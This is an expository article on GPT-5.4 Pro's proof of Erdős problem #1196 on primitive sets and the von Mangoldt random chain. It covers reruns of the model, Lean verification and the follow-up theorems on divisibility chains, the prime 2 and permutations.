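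According to Tao, the new element is the coupling that makes the zeta distributions for all s into a single divisibility chain. He credited it to both the AI proofs and the human analysis that followed. Alexeev and colleagues trace the process to several proofs that a group called Arb Research generated with GPT-5.4, where it was implicit. It therefore does not come from Price's original run, although its jumps are the von Mangoldt chain from that run.

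Tao based this account of the precursors partly on a literature review by Google's Gemini, and he credited an AI search with finding the link to Athreya and Karlin. Such a search could have missed an earlier version of the coupling, particularly since each part of the coupling is simple. But probabilists had described random removal of prime factors long before 2026, so The Decoder was wrong to call the connection previously undescribed. Tao's more careful claim, that the new work made the connection tighter and more explicit, is consistent with these precursors.

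### How much the link matters

In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao proposes a "developmental anatomy of integers". The existing anatomy of integers treats a large integer as a static object and its prime factors as organs. In Tao's version, the integer would develop over time by gaining or losing primes, and it could pass through at most one member of a primitive set.

So far this link is mostly a research program. Tao sketched how to derive some results about typical integers from the zeta process, but all of them were already known in stronger forms. The process has helped with at least one open question, about long divisibility chains, but that question is closely related to the original problem. It is not yet clear whether the process will lead to new theorems about typical integers.

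Tao told Scientific American that "we have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", but that the jury was still out on its long-term significance. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who has criticized the hype around AI in mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting" in Castelvecchi's article. He did not think the same of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

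By November 2026, at least one paper on another subject had mentioned the zeta process. Bogachev and colleagues cite it as a recent use of Golomb's description of Z_s. They want to generate Z_s exactly on a computer, together with its prime factorization. This is difficult because there are infinitely many primes to consider and, when s is close to 1, Z_s is usually too large to factor afterwards.

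Their method assigns each integer m ≥ 2 an independent event with probability m^(−s). Random points from a Poisson process determine which finitely many events occur. The algorithm then discards every m that is not prime and chooses an exponent for each remaining prime. It treats the prime 2 separately to save time. It needs about 0.88/(s − 1) points on average, or fewer than 90 at s = 1.01. To their knowledge, this is the first exact method for the task.

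The algorithm works with one value of s at a time, so it does not use the coupling. It could still be useful for experiments with the zeta process, because it provides an exact starting point at any s > 1. The downward steps from there are easy to simulate, since the von Mangoldt rule depends only on the prime factorization of the current number.

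## How the model reached the argument

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof came from a single message. Price published the conversation, including a summary of the model's reasoning, but the summary does not show where the von Mangoldt chain came from. Ten later runs of the same model on the same problem give better evidence about how hard the proof was to find.

### The prompt

A commenter copied out Price's prompt in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt begins with an instruction not to search the internet, then describes the task as a test of how well the model can craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". It gives the topic as "number theory and primitive sets" and asks for a full unconditional proof or disproof, meaning one that does not assume any unproved conjecture. The problem comes next, followed by a reminder that the argument may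 need creative and novel elements. The model reasoned for 80 minutes and 17 seconds before answering.

The prompt contained more than the problem, but the additions included no mathematical hints. They didn't suggest a method, mention random chains or indicate whether the conjecture is true. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price entered the problem statement "without other information", which is correct with regard to the mathematics. The copy on Hacker News has a placeholder where the problem stood, so it doesn't show whether Price also pasted in the notes from Bloom's page, which cite Lichtman's bound of 1.399. Those notes would have given the model earlier results, but no method for improving on them.

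It is unclear whether the prompt's wording helped. One reader on Hacker News thought the ban on searching was crucial, since search results showing that the problem was open might lead a model to treat it as unsolvable. Another wondered whether the request for creativity made the difference. No one has tested either idea against a plain prompt.

Price described the result as a one-shot solution. Another Erdős problem, #851, had taken him more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

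### Recognizing the result

Price told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He sent the solution to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Late in 2025 the two had started giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems chosen at random from Bloom's website. According to Castelvecchi, they routinely feed the chatbot's solutions back to it, ask it to find errors, and have it try again until it replies that the proof looks correct.

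Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI according to The Decoder, saw that this solution was special and alerted experts. Lichtman learned of it from an unexpected email, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*. StationLM's *More or Less*, a page about a radio program, quotes him as saying that he spent about an hour sifting through the raw output before it was clear to him that the proof was correct and the idea "very nice".

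He was less impressed by the writing. He told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to understand it, even though the model had spent about another 30 minutes turning its solution into a paper.

Without such a reader, a correct proof can go unnoticed. One person in pr337h4m's thread gave the problem to a Pro model, got an answer after 20 minutes, and wrote that they didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether it worked.

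### What the reasoning summary shows

ChatGPT displays only a summary of a model's reasoning. Tao read the summary for this run and described it on Bloom's website. Early on, the model's reasoning included the idea of controlling antichains with a random chain that has suitable hitting probabilities, as Lubell did. The final proof works in essentially this way.

About halfway through, the model seemed to abandon the idea. It tried quite different directions and at one point began to look for counterexamples, which was not necessarily a lapse, since the prompt had asked for a proof or a disproof. It then returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the Mertens chain, which on their own give the old bound e^γ.

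The von Mangoldt function is central to the answer but does not appear in the summary. Tao found this odd and concluded that the summary "sheds no light" on how the model arrived at that process. He called the train of thought chaotic and full of dead ends, but added that the early thinking of many human mathematicians would probably look similar.

A summary leaves out most of the original, so the von Mangoldt function's absence from this one is weak evidence of when the model first tried it. The model may have tried the function early and returned to it several times, or it may have reached it only in the last few minutes.

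Tao wanted to find when the idea first appeared and when the model selected it after dropping so many others. Solving a problem also requires filtering out bad ideas, and he saw almost no sign of this filtering in the summary. Yet the model had carried out all the technical steps that turn the idea into a proof.

### Asking the model afterwards

On 17 April a computer scientist continued Price's conversation and asked GPT-5.4 Pro to trace the origins of its solution. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote the questions and summarized the answers. According to that summary, the questioning did not establish when the von Mangoldt route first appeared or when it clearly completed the proof.

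The model's explanation for why this route survived was that "its defects were more repairable" than those of its rivals. Each apparent problem became a check, which the argument then passed. The main rival sorted numbers by their smallest prime factor and used only primes. That approach kept producing the same error after several attempted repairs.

This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a record of how the model reached the argument. The model produced it with the finished proof already in the conversation, and anyone can use a finished proof to construct a sensible account of why its steps were right. The model may also have had no access to its original hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that follow-up questions work better when a model still has that access, but that even then the answers would not be fully faithful. Tao found the log "somewhat helpful" but inconclusive on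 the most important points.

If OpenAI published the model's full reasoning, readers could see where the von Mangoldt function first comes up. They might still not learn why the model used it, since the function could appear without explanation. A commenter on Bloom's website guessed that OpenAI withholds the reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it.

### A route through the algebra

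Another commenter suggested that the model could have found the rule by working backward from the form the answer had to take. For a general rule with step probabilities w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is again the total of w over the divisors of n, and for the weight 1/(n log n), the ratio of inflow to weight at m is

log m × sum of w(q)/(q log(mq) C(mq)) over all q ≥ 2.

This ratio must be at most 1 for every m, but C(mq) could depend on the prime factors of mq in a complicated way. When the commenter worked through the problem with GPT-5.4 Thinking, that model strongly favored C(mq) = log(mq), because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify". That choice determines w, because only w = Λ gives a total of log n for every n.

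The commenter admitted that these reasons are rather ad hoc. Simplicity alone does not single out log n. With C(n) = log² n, w is also nonnegative, and the ratio still depends only on the size of m and is close to 1 for large m. But this rule often removes two different primes at once. From 6, for example, it goes straight to 1 with probability 0.47. It therefore jumps over primitive sets much more often, and for sets of large numbers it gives a bound of about 1.5 instead of 1.

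Still, log n is the simplest choice and the first one most people would try. The suggestion shows that a solver already looking for a random division rule can reach the von Mangoldt chain in two short steps. But the commenter and GPT-5.4 Thinking were reverse engineering a proof they already had, so GPT-5.4 Pro may have found the chain another way.

### Ten more runs

Tao suspected that there might be no coherent strategy to find. People were giving Erdős problems to thousands of instances of these models, and few results besides the successes became public. This proof could have come from "throwing things repeatedly at the wall and seeing what sticks". He proposed running the model on the problem again without internet access, and asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment in advance and commit to reporting the results, good or bad.

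Arb Research then shared ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with him. Gavin Leech of Arb supplied the running times, and another commenter posted them on Bloom's website with the lengths of the answers.

| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Claimed a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | no |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | yes |
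| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | no |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | yes |

Eight runs produced claimed proofs, taking 55 minutes on average, and all eight were faster than Price's run. The answers from the other two were the longest, but only described the conjecture as plausible. Leech thought that run 8, which stopped after two minutes, might have failed for technical reasons.

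Almost all the runs built a random chain with good hitting probabilities. Several went further than the original and proved that the exact weight ν_Λ sums to at most 1 over every primitive set. None highlighted the von Mangoldt chain or used flow networks. Runs 4 and 7 built their divisibility chain from exponential clocks attached to the primes.

At least some of these runs found the same mathematical object as Price's run in a different way, since ν_Λ is the hitting probability of the von Mangoldt chain run upward.

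### How much was luck?

If GPT-5.4 Pro had only a 10% chance of solving the problem, it would succeed in eight or more of ten runs less than once in two million such experiments. Even with a 50% chance, it would do so only about once in eighteen. Finding a proof was therefore not luck, though finding this particular version may have been, since only one of the eleven known runs put the von Mangoldt chain at the center. One commenter took the variety of workable proofs as a sign that the method is robust.

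This calculation assumes that the eight proofs are correct. Tao's count came from a quick reading of what the runs claimed. Alexeev and colleagues later called several of the eight proofs of the theorem, but did not say that anyone had checked all of them in detail.

The runs also fell short of the experiment Tao had proposed. Arb asked the model not to search the internet instead of disconnecting it, and there is no sign that Arb announced the runs beforehand. However, the model's answers don't contain the von Mangoldt chain, which we would expect to see if it had looked up the published solution. This is fairly good evidence that the model did not copy Price's proof.

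Contamination from training data is harder to rule out because it is a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. No earlier proof of the conjecture has been found, so #1196 seems to be nearer the recombination end. The model could have learned from Lubell's argument, the von Mangoldt identity and Lichtman's papers.

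Hacker News readers also tried the problem. According to pr337h4m's thread, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a claimed proof of the same bound, 1 + O(1/log x), in 17 minutes, while someone on the free plan did not come close. These attempts came after the solution was online, so they are weaker evidence than Arb's.

A success rate near 80% also suggests that few people had tried this problem with GPT-5.4 Pro before Price did. If many had, one of them would probably have gotten a proof, although they might not have recognized it.

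### The missing failures

The ten runs let us estimate the model's success rate on one problem, which people chose for further study because a model had already solved it. Price and Barreto began by picking Erdős problems at random, and the runs don't measure how likely the model was to solve a problem picked that way.

Broader counts gave much lower rates. A database of AI attempts compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had a success rate of 1 to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarizes another project, in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website and experts assessed its output. The experts classified 13 conjectures as addressed. For eight of these, the system had found an existing solution in the literature, so only five solutions were apparently new.

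The best-known public list of AI work on Erdős problems cannot be used to calculate such a rate. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the list is selective, mixes correct solutions with partial and wrong ones, and does not record how many problems people tried.

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because they leave out how many problems the models attempted. They built their benchmark to include that number. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős conjectures still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must prove or disprove it in Lean without human help or internet access. In the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and four other models solved none.

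*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, and many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The announcements therefore show that a quarter of a very hard list was solved within three months, but not how many problems would be solved with one fixed attempt at each.

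The result of even a controlled test depends on the kind of answer it requires. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) tested seven AI agents on open and recently solved problems and found that they rarely rediscovered a known solution without access to outside material. Arb's rate of eight out of ten is much higher, but the answers in its runs were in ordinary mathematical prose, whereas *OpenFrontiers* counted only proofs that passed two Lean checkers. A model can have a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, especially if Lean's library lacks the standard results it needs.

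### What the Lean check certifies

Price's solution was formalized in a separate step. Castelvecchi reports that Barreto did this with software from Math Inc., a California start-up. The software was an AI system named Gauss. Castelvecchi calls the proof a rare one that could be certified automatically. According to the blog post *21st Century Mathematics* (2026), the Lean check and a simpler proof by Tao followed within two days of Price's prompt.

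Lean's kernel, a small program that everything else relies on, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however well they explained it. This removes the worry that a persuasive argument of several pages contains a subtle gap.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. The order of the quantifiers is an obvious risk, because Lean would also accept a proof of the trivial version, in which the error term may depend on the set. Checking a few lines of definitions is much easier than checking a whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

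Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark guards against several other ways a formal proof can mislead, including adding the desired result as an axiom, leaving a gap marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry", and redefining a term so that the statement becomes easy to prove. Its checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

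The formalization of #1196 verifies the theorem and one proof of it. Alexeev and colleagues describe that proof as a version of their own, so the formalization does not verify every sentence of the model's original output. It also does not show where the idea came from or whether the argument is new.

### Generating, verifying and digesting

In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. By digesting he means turning the proof into a coherent account that connects it to past work and future directions. The first two stages were extremely fast with AI tools, but the third was slower and needed expert human attention.

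The model generated the proof in 80 minutes, and the Lean check took at most two days. The paper by Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others appeared three weeks after the prompt, and Tao still called it a work in progress. By then, only two of its six main theorems had a Lean proof.

The model's raw output gave one bound for one problem. While digesting it, experts also turned it into a general method.

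Tao tentatively suggests that these models are good at explaining a story that people have already worked out, but still weak at developing a strategy and constructing a new story. This fits the poor writing that Lichtman described and the lack of a visible plan in the reasoning summary. The division of labor between people and models was not strict, however. The authors also used ChatGPT to search the literature, and a run of GPT-5.4 Pro much like Price's proved another of the paper's six theorems, a conjecture about divisibility chains.

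## What else the method proves, and where it stops

The von Mangoldt chain proves #1196 without adjustment. In the same paper, Alexeev and colleagues prove five more theorems by changing the chain, where it stops, or the weight it uses. Three of the five had been open problems. Others have since applied the method to a variant of divisibility, to polynomials and to permutations.

### The primes have the largest Erdős sum

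Lichtman's 2022 proof that the primes have the largest Erdős sum, problem #164 on Bloom's website, is 21 pages long in its published version. A random chain gives a much shorter proof.

The main proof of #1196 already gives a bound of about 1.798 for sets of numbers above 1, which is close to 1.6366. The excess is the mass that jumps straight from higher prime powers to 1, and the new proof sends this mass to the primes instead.

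The von Mangoldt chain can be modified to stop at the primes instead of at 1. A number with at least two different prime factors cannot reach 1 in one step, so the steps from it stay the same. From p^k, where k ≥ 2, the original chain divides by p, p², ..., p^k with probability 1/k each. The modified chain goes to p whenever the original would go to 1. From 8, for example, it goes to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3.

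Next we check that the weight 1/(n log n) is still sub-invariant. For composite numbers nothing has changed. A prime p now receives an extra 1/k of the weight of each p^k, which is 1/(k p^k log p). Relative to the weight of p, the extra inflow is

1/(2² p) + 1/(3² p²) + 1/(4² p³) + ...

For p = 2 this is 0.164. The original inflow to 2 was 0.553 of its weight, so the total is about 0.72.

For a general prime, let r = log p/log 2. We saw that the original inflow, as a fraction of the weight, is at most the sum of r/(r+t)² over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since this function of t is convex, each term is at most the average of the function from t − 1/2 to t + 1/2. The sum is therefore at most

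r/(r + 1/2) = 1 − 1/(2r + 1),

which leaves room for an extra inflow of 1/(2r + 1). This is at least 1/(2p − 1), because r ≤ p − 1. The extra inflow is at most (1/4)(1/p + 1/p² + ...) = 1/(4(p − 1)), which is smaller.

The chain can also be reversed, as in the second proof of #1196, and started with mass 1/(p log p) at each prime p. By induction, every n > 1 then has a hitting mass of exactly 1/(n log n). Mass left over at any number goes to the extra state ∞. The starting mass totals about 1.6366, and each portion of it meets a primitive set at most once, so no primitive set has an Erdős sum larger than that total.

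About 28% of the mass at 2 goes directly to ∞. A primitive set that does not contain 2 misses all of this mass, so its Erdős sum is at most about 1.43. Some mass also goes directly from each of the other primes to ∞, so only the set of all primes attains the maximum.

The argument also works if we allow only primes from some list Q, and the primes in Q then have the largest sum. More generally, if a weight is sub-invariant, no primitive set has a larger total weight than the chain's stopping points.

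### Even numbers and the prime 2

Lichtman and Pomerance suggested splitting a primitive set according to the smallest prime factor of each member. They call a prime p Erdős-strong if the members with smallest prime factor p always contribute at most 1/(p log p), the amount p itself would contribute. If every prime is Erdős-strong, adding these bounds gives another proof of #164. Lichtman showed in 2022 that all odd primes are Erdős-strong, but the case of 2 remained open.

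For p = 2, the claim is that any primitive set of even numbers has an Erdős sum of at most 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.7213. The set of doubled primes (4, 6, 10, 14 and so on) has an Erdős sum of only about 0.525.

Alexeev and colleagues prove the claim with the original von Mangoldt chain and a different weight. Halving the members of the set gives another primitive set, which may now contain 1. An even number 2n contributes 1/(2n log(2n)), so after setting aside the factor 1/2, the natural weight for n is 1/(n log(2n)).

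The inflow to m under this weight is the sum of Λ(q)/(mq log(mq) log(2mq)) over all q. To estimate it, write

1/(log a log(2a)) = ∫ a^(−u) (1 − 2^(−u))/log 2 du, with u running from 0 to infinity,

and put a = mq. Summing over q brings in F(u), the sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+u), which is at most log 2/(2^u − 1). The factors involving 2 then combine into 2^(−u), and m times the inflow is at most

∫ (2m)^(−u) du = 1/log(2m).

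So the inflow to m is at most the weight of m. The simpler bound F(u) ≤ 1/u would be too weak.

The reversed chain now starts at 1 with mass 1/log 2. Jumps don't invalidate the argument because every downward route ends at 1, which is the prime 2 after halving. Every primitive set of halved numbers therefore has weight at most 1/log 2, and restoring the factor 1/2 gives the bound 1/(2 log 2). A similar argument for an odd prime p, using only numbers with no prime factor below p, recovers Lichtman's result.

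### The odd Banks-Martin theorem

In *Optimal primitive sets with restricted primes*, Banks and Martin (2013) consider primitive sets whose members each have at least k prime factors, all from a list of primes Q. They conjecture that none of these sets has a larger Erdős sum than the set of products of exactly k primes from Q.

This is false if Q contains all the primes, because the products of seven primes have a larger sum than the products of six. Lichtman proposed excluding the prime 2, and Alexeev and colleagues prove the conjecture in that form.

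In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao states the theorem for numbers with "at most" k prime factors, but the condition should be "at least". The "at most" version fails for k = 2 because the odd primes have a sum of 0.915, which is larger than the sum of about 0.62 for products of exactly two odd primes.

The proof needs a chain that stops at the products of k primes and never jumps over them, so it may remove only one prime at a time. The plain prime-only rule does not preserve 1/(n log n) well enough, so the proof uses the repaired version, which multiplies the weight of each prime by β_p = p/(p − 2). If v_p(n) is the number of times p divides n, the chain moves from n to n/p with probability

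v_p(n) β_p log p/λ(n), where λ(n) = sum of v_p(n) β_p log p over all primes p dividing n.

To see where p − 2 comes from, we divide the inflow to m by the weight of m. This gives a sum over primes p in which each term contains the factor v_p(m) + 1. We split this factor into v_p(m) and 1, and write L for log m and λ for λ(m).

- The v_p(m) parts add up to at most (1/λ) × (sum of v_p(m) β_p (log p)/p). Since β_p/p = (β_p − 1)/2, this equals 1/2 − L/(2λ).
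- The other parts add up to at most 1/2 + L/(2λ). This uses an inequality for the odd primes, that the sum of log p/((p − 2)p^u) is at most 1/u for every u > 0.

The two bounds add up to 1, so the weight is sub-invariant. The formula for β_p makes the terms in L/(2λ) cancel, but it breaks down at p = 2. No other choice would make the proof work there, because the theorem is false when Q contains all the primes.

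One consequence is that, for any list of odd primes, the sum over products of exactly k primes from the list never increases as k grows. For the list of all odd primes, the sum falls from 0.915 toward 1/2.

The theorem also gives another proof of #1196, without the rate 1/log x. Take a primitive set of very large numbers. Members with fewer than k odd prime factors have a negligible total weight, so we can ignore them. Write each of the others as 2^j times an odd number. For each j, the odd numbers form a primitive set, and each has at least k prime factors. The theorem bounds their Erdős sum by s_k, the sum over products of exactly k odd primes. Multiplying by 2^j reduces the sum by a factor of at least 2^j, so the total is at most

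s_k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 2s_k.

As k grows, s_k tends to 1/2, and the bound tends to 1.

### Long divisibility chains in dense sets

Erdős problem #1217 concerns long divisibility chains inside a set A that is dense on the doubly logarithmic scale. Let Δ be the upper limit of the Erdős sum of the members of A up to x, divided by log log x. Dense here means that Δ > 0. By the theorem, such a set contains an infinite divisibility chain whose number of terms up to x, divided by log log x, has an upper limit of at least Δ. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured this in 1966 for a smaller class of sets.

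The theorem is nearly sharp for some sets, though not for the set of all integers, where the powers of 2 form a far longer chain than the theorem guarantees. One example is the set of all n with at most 1.01 log log n prime factors. By the Hardy-Ramanujan law, this set contains almost all integers, so Δ = 1. Each step of a divisibility chain adds at least one prime factor, so a chain in this set has at most about 1.01 log log x terms up to x.

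The proof uses the upward von Mangoldt chain, which starts at 1 and hits each n with probability ν_Λ(n), the exact weight that is close to 1/(n log n). Let H(x) be the number of members of A up to x that the chain visits. The average of H(x) is the sum of ν_Λ(n) over all members n of A up to x, so it differs from the Erdős sum over the same n by only O(1). There are therefore arbitrarily large x for which the average of H(x)/log log x is close to Δ, and for each of these x some divisibility chain contains at least the average number of members of A up to x.

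This does not yet give one infinite chain, because the chain might have to be different for each x. Alexeev and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to join such finite chains.

An average can also come entirely from rare events. Suppose that at the j-th value of x, the ratio H(x)/log log x were j²Δ with probability 1/j² and otherwise 0. Its average would always be Δ. But the probabilities 1/j² have a finite sum, so the ratio would be nonzero only finitely many times along a typical chain. The average of the squared ratio would be j²Δ², which grows without limit. The proof rules this out by showing that the average of H(x)² is at most a constant times (log log x)².

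The square of H(x) is at most twice the number of pairs m ≤ n of visited members up to x. If the chain visits n, it has visited at most Ω(n) numbers from 2 up to n, where Ω(n) is the number of prime factors of n counted with repeats. The average of H(x)² is therefore at most about

2 × (sum of Ω(n)ν_Λ(n) over all n ≤ x).

Ω(n) is also the number of prime powers that divide n. The multiples of p^j have at most about 1/p^j of the total weight up to x, and the sum of 1/p^j over prime powers up to x is about log log x. The total weight is also about log log x, which gives the required bound.

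Given the bound on the squares, a standard result called the reverse Fatou lemma shows that the upper limit of H(x)/log log x is at least Δ with positive probability, so at least one infinite chain has this property. Tao posted a version of the argument on Bloom's website that uses the zeta process, adapting a solution someone had already posted for #1217.

### A different kind of divisibility

Problem #858 weakens the condition on the set. Let A be a set of integers from 1 to N in which no member equals a·t, where a is another member and every prime factor of t is greater than a. How large can the sum of 1/n over A be, compared with log N?

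If A is primitive, the ratio tends to 0 as N grows. Under the weaker condition, it can stay above a positive constant. The integers from √N to N satisfy the condition, since at > a² ≥ N, and their sum is about half of log N. According to Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #858*, Przemek Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro proved that the largest possible ratio tends to 0.6187.... (The paper by Alexeev and colleagues requires the prime factors of t to be at least N, an apparent slip that would make the condition almost empty.)

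These sets are antichains in a new partial order, in which a lies below at only when all the prime factors of t exceed a. Tao summarized the proof as a flow in which the whole weight of each number n > 1, which is 1/n, moves to the largest number below n in this order. For example, the weight of 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 moves to 6, since 7 > 6, and the weight of 6 moves to 2. But the weight of 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 moves directly to 2, because 5 < 6 and so 6 does not lie below 30.

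For n above about N^0.2804, the numbers that flow directly into n have a smaller total weight than n, so keeping n is better. For smaller n, they have a larger total weight, so replacing n with them is better. The best set therefore consists essentially of the numbers above this threshold whose next step takes them below it.

Will Sawin extended several of the theorems to polynomials over a finite field, and Ofir Gorodetsky extended several to permutations. In the polynomial version, irreducible polynomials replace primes and the degree replaces the logarithm. The degrees of the irreducible factors add up to the degree of the polynomial, so they give a rule for random division just as the von Mangoldt identity does. Tao suggested on Bloom's website that this might be a good setting for testing other such rules.

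For permutations, the cycles play the part of primes, and one permutation lies below another if we can obtain it by deleting cycles and relabeling the remaining objects in order. A natural rule picks one of the n objects at random and deletes its cycle. Give every permutation of n objects the weight 1/(n + 1)!, so that all n! of them together have weight 1/(n + 1). In a random permutation of m objects, the cycle through a given object is equally likely to have any length from 1 to m, so a step is equally likely to leave 0, 1, ..., m − 1 objects. The total inflow to permutations of n objects is therefore

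sum of 1/(m(m + 1)) over all m > n = 1/(n + 1),

and by symmetry it is spread evenly over them.

The weight is therefore exactly invariant, and the chain removes one cycle at a time, so it never jumps. Every antichain of permutations has total weight at most 1, with no error term. For every k, the permutations with exactly k cycles have total weight exactly 1. The errors in the integer version come from irregularities that permutations do not have.

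### How much came from AI

| Result | Before April 2026 | AI's part in the new proof | Lean proof by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes have the largest sum (#164) | Lichtman proved it in 2022 | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted; people supplied the chain and key inequalities | yes |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped | yes |
| Odd Banks-Martin theorem | open | an early GPT-5.5 Pro assisted; ChatGPT ran numerical tests | no |
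| Long divisibility chains (#1217) | open | GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof in an autonomous run | no |
| Weaker divisibility condition (#858) | open | GPT-5.4 Pro, over many exchanges with Chojecki | partial |

The most autonomous result, #1217, needs only random rules that had already appeared in proofs of #1196. The chain had to be redesigned for #164, and people did that work. The disclosure by Alexeev and colleagues is too brief to show who contributed what to the theorems about 2 and about odd primes.

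Boris Alexeev, the paper's first author, used OpenAI's Codex to produce a Lean file with the proofs for #164 and the prime 2. Together with #1196, three of the six main theorems have Lean proofs, although Tao counts two in his blog post. For #858, Chojecki wrote on Bloom's website that one prompt had not been enough and called the first write-up "messy". An AI prover named Aristotle later formalized a shorter version, but left gaps for Mertens' theorem and another analytic estimate.

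### Limits on precision

The error term in #1196 is the most obvious thing to improve. By duality, some random chain proves the best possible bound, so the difficulty is finding that chain. Alexeev and colleagues suspect that jumps limit the error term the von Mangoldt chain can give. Preventing jumps is not enough, though, because the prime-only rule, which has none, still leaves an error of order 1/log x with the weight 1/(n log n).

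A commenter on Bloom's website, apparently Sawin, suggested another rule that removes single primes. It divides n by p with probability log p/log s(n), where s(n) is the product of the distinct primes dividing n. For n = 12, it removes 2 with probability 0.387, compared with 0.558 under the prime-only rule. The commenter thought the invariant weight might be smoother but expected no elegant formula. He also doubted that a clever argument could make up for a poor weight, because finding the weight is nearly the dual of the original problem.

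Precision is also a problem for the weight 1/n. For a primitive set A, Behrend's 1935 inequality bounds the sum of 1/n over members of A up to x by a constant times log x/√(log log x). Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy extended the bound in 2004 to members between y/x and y, for any y ≥ x. Alexeev and colleagues reprove this extension with an upward random walk. The walk starts at a number with no prime factor below x and repeatedly multiplies it by a random power of a prime up to x, choosing p^j with probability roughly proportional to 1/p^j.

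If the part of n made from these primes is a product of k powers of different primes, the walk can build it in k! orders. Adding up their probabilities gives n a hitting mass of at least about

(1/n) × k!/Z^k, where Z = log log x + O(1),

apart from a factor that does not depend on n. Now k!/Z^k is 1 divided by e^Z × P(k), where P(k) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean Z equals k. Since P(k) is never larger than about 1/√(2πZ), every n has a hitting mass of at least about √(2πZ)/(n e^Z). This is where the factor √(log log x) comes from.

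Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi proved in 1967 that the best possible bound for members up to x is log x/√(2π log log x), to leading order. The random walk does not recover the constant 1/√(2π), because the proof determines Z only up to a bounded error, and therefore e^Z only up to a constant factor. It also estimates the total starting mass only up to a constant factor. By duality, some random chain gives the sharp constant, but Alexeev and colleagues did not find one.

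### Conditions that do not come from a partial order

The method uses only the fact that a primitive set meets each divisibility chain at most once, so it cannot use stronger conditions that involve several members at a time. *A generalization of primitive sets and a conjecture of Erdős* (Chan, Lichtman and Pomerance, 2020) studies 2-primitive sets, in which no member divides the product of two others. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive but not 2-primitive, because 6 divides 4 × 9 = 36. A 2-primitive set cannot be much denser than the primes. When all its members exceed a large x, its Erdős sum is therefore at most about 1/log x, but the random chain still gives a bound close to 1.

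Problem #143 has no partial order to work with. It asks whether the sum of 1/(x log x) must converge for a set of real numbers x ≥ 2 in which no multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. For whole numbers, this condition is the same as being primitive, because two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. Erdős's 1935 theorem then gives convergence.

For real numbers, however, x can nearly divide y, and y nearly divide z, without x nearly dividing z. For example, 10 nearly divides 20.9, since 2 × 10 is within 1 of it, and 20.9 divides 104.5 exactly, but no multiple of 10 is within 4 of 104.5. A random process that divides approximately could therefore visit two members of the set, and the bound on the total hitting mass would fail.

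Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman (2025), in *Erdős's integer dilation approximation problem and GCD graphs*, used a different method to prove a weaker result, that for such a set the sum of 1/x over members up to N, divided by log N, tends to 0. Their result also holds with any fixed distance ε > 0 in place of 1. The proof uses GCD graphs, which Koukoulopoulos and James Maynard introduced to study how well fractions approximate real numbers. The result settled one of two conditions that Erdős proposed in 1948. The other is the question about the sum of 1/(x log x), which Alexeev and colleagues still listed as open in May 2026.
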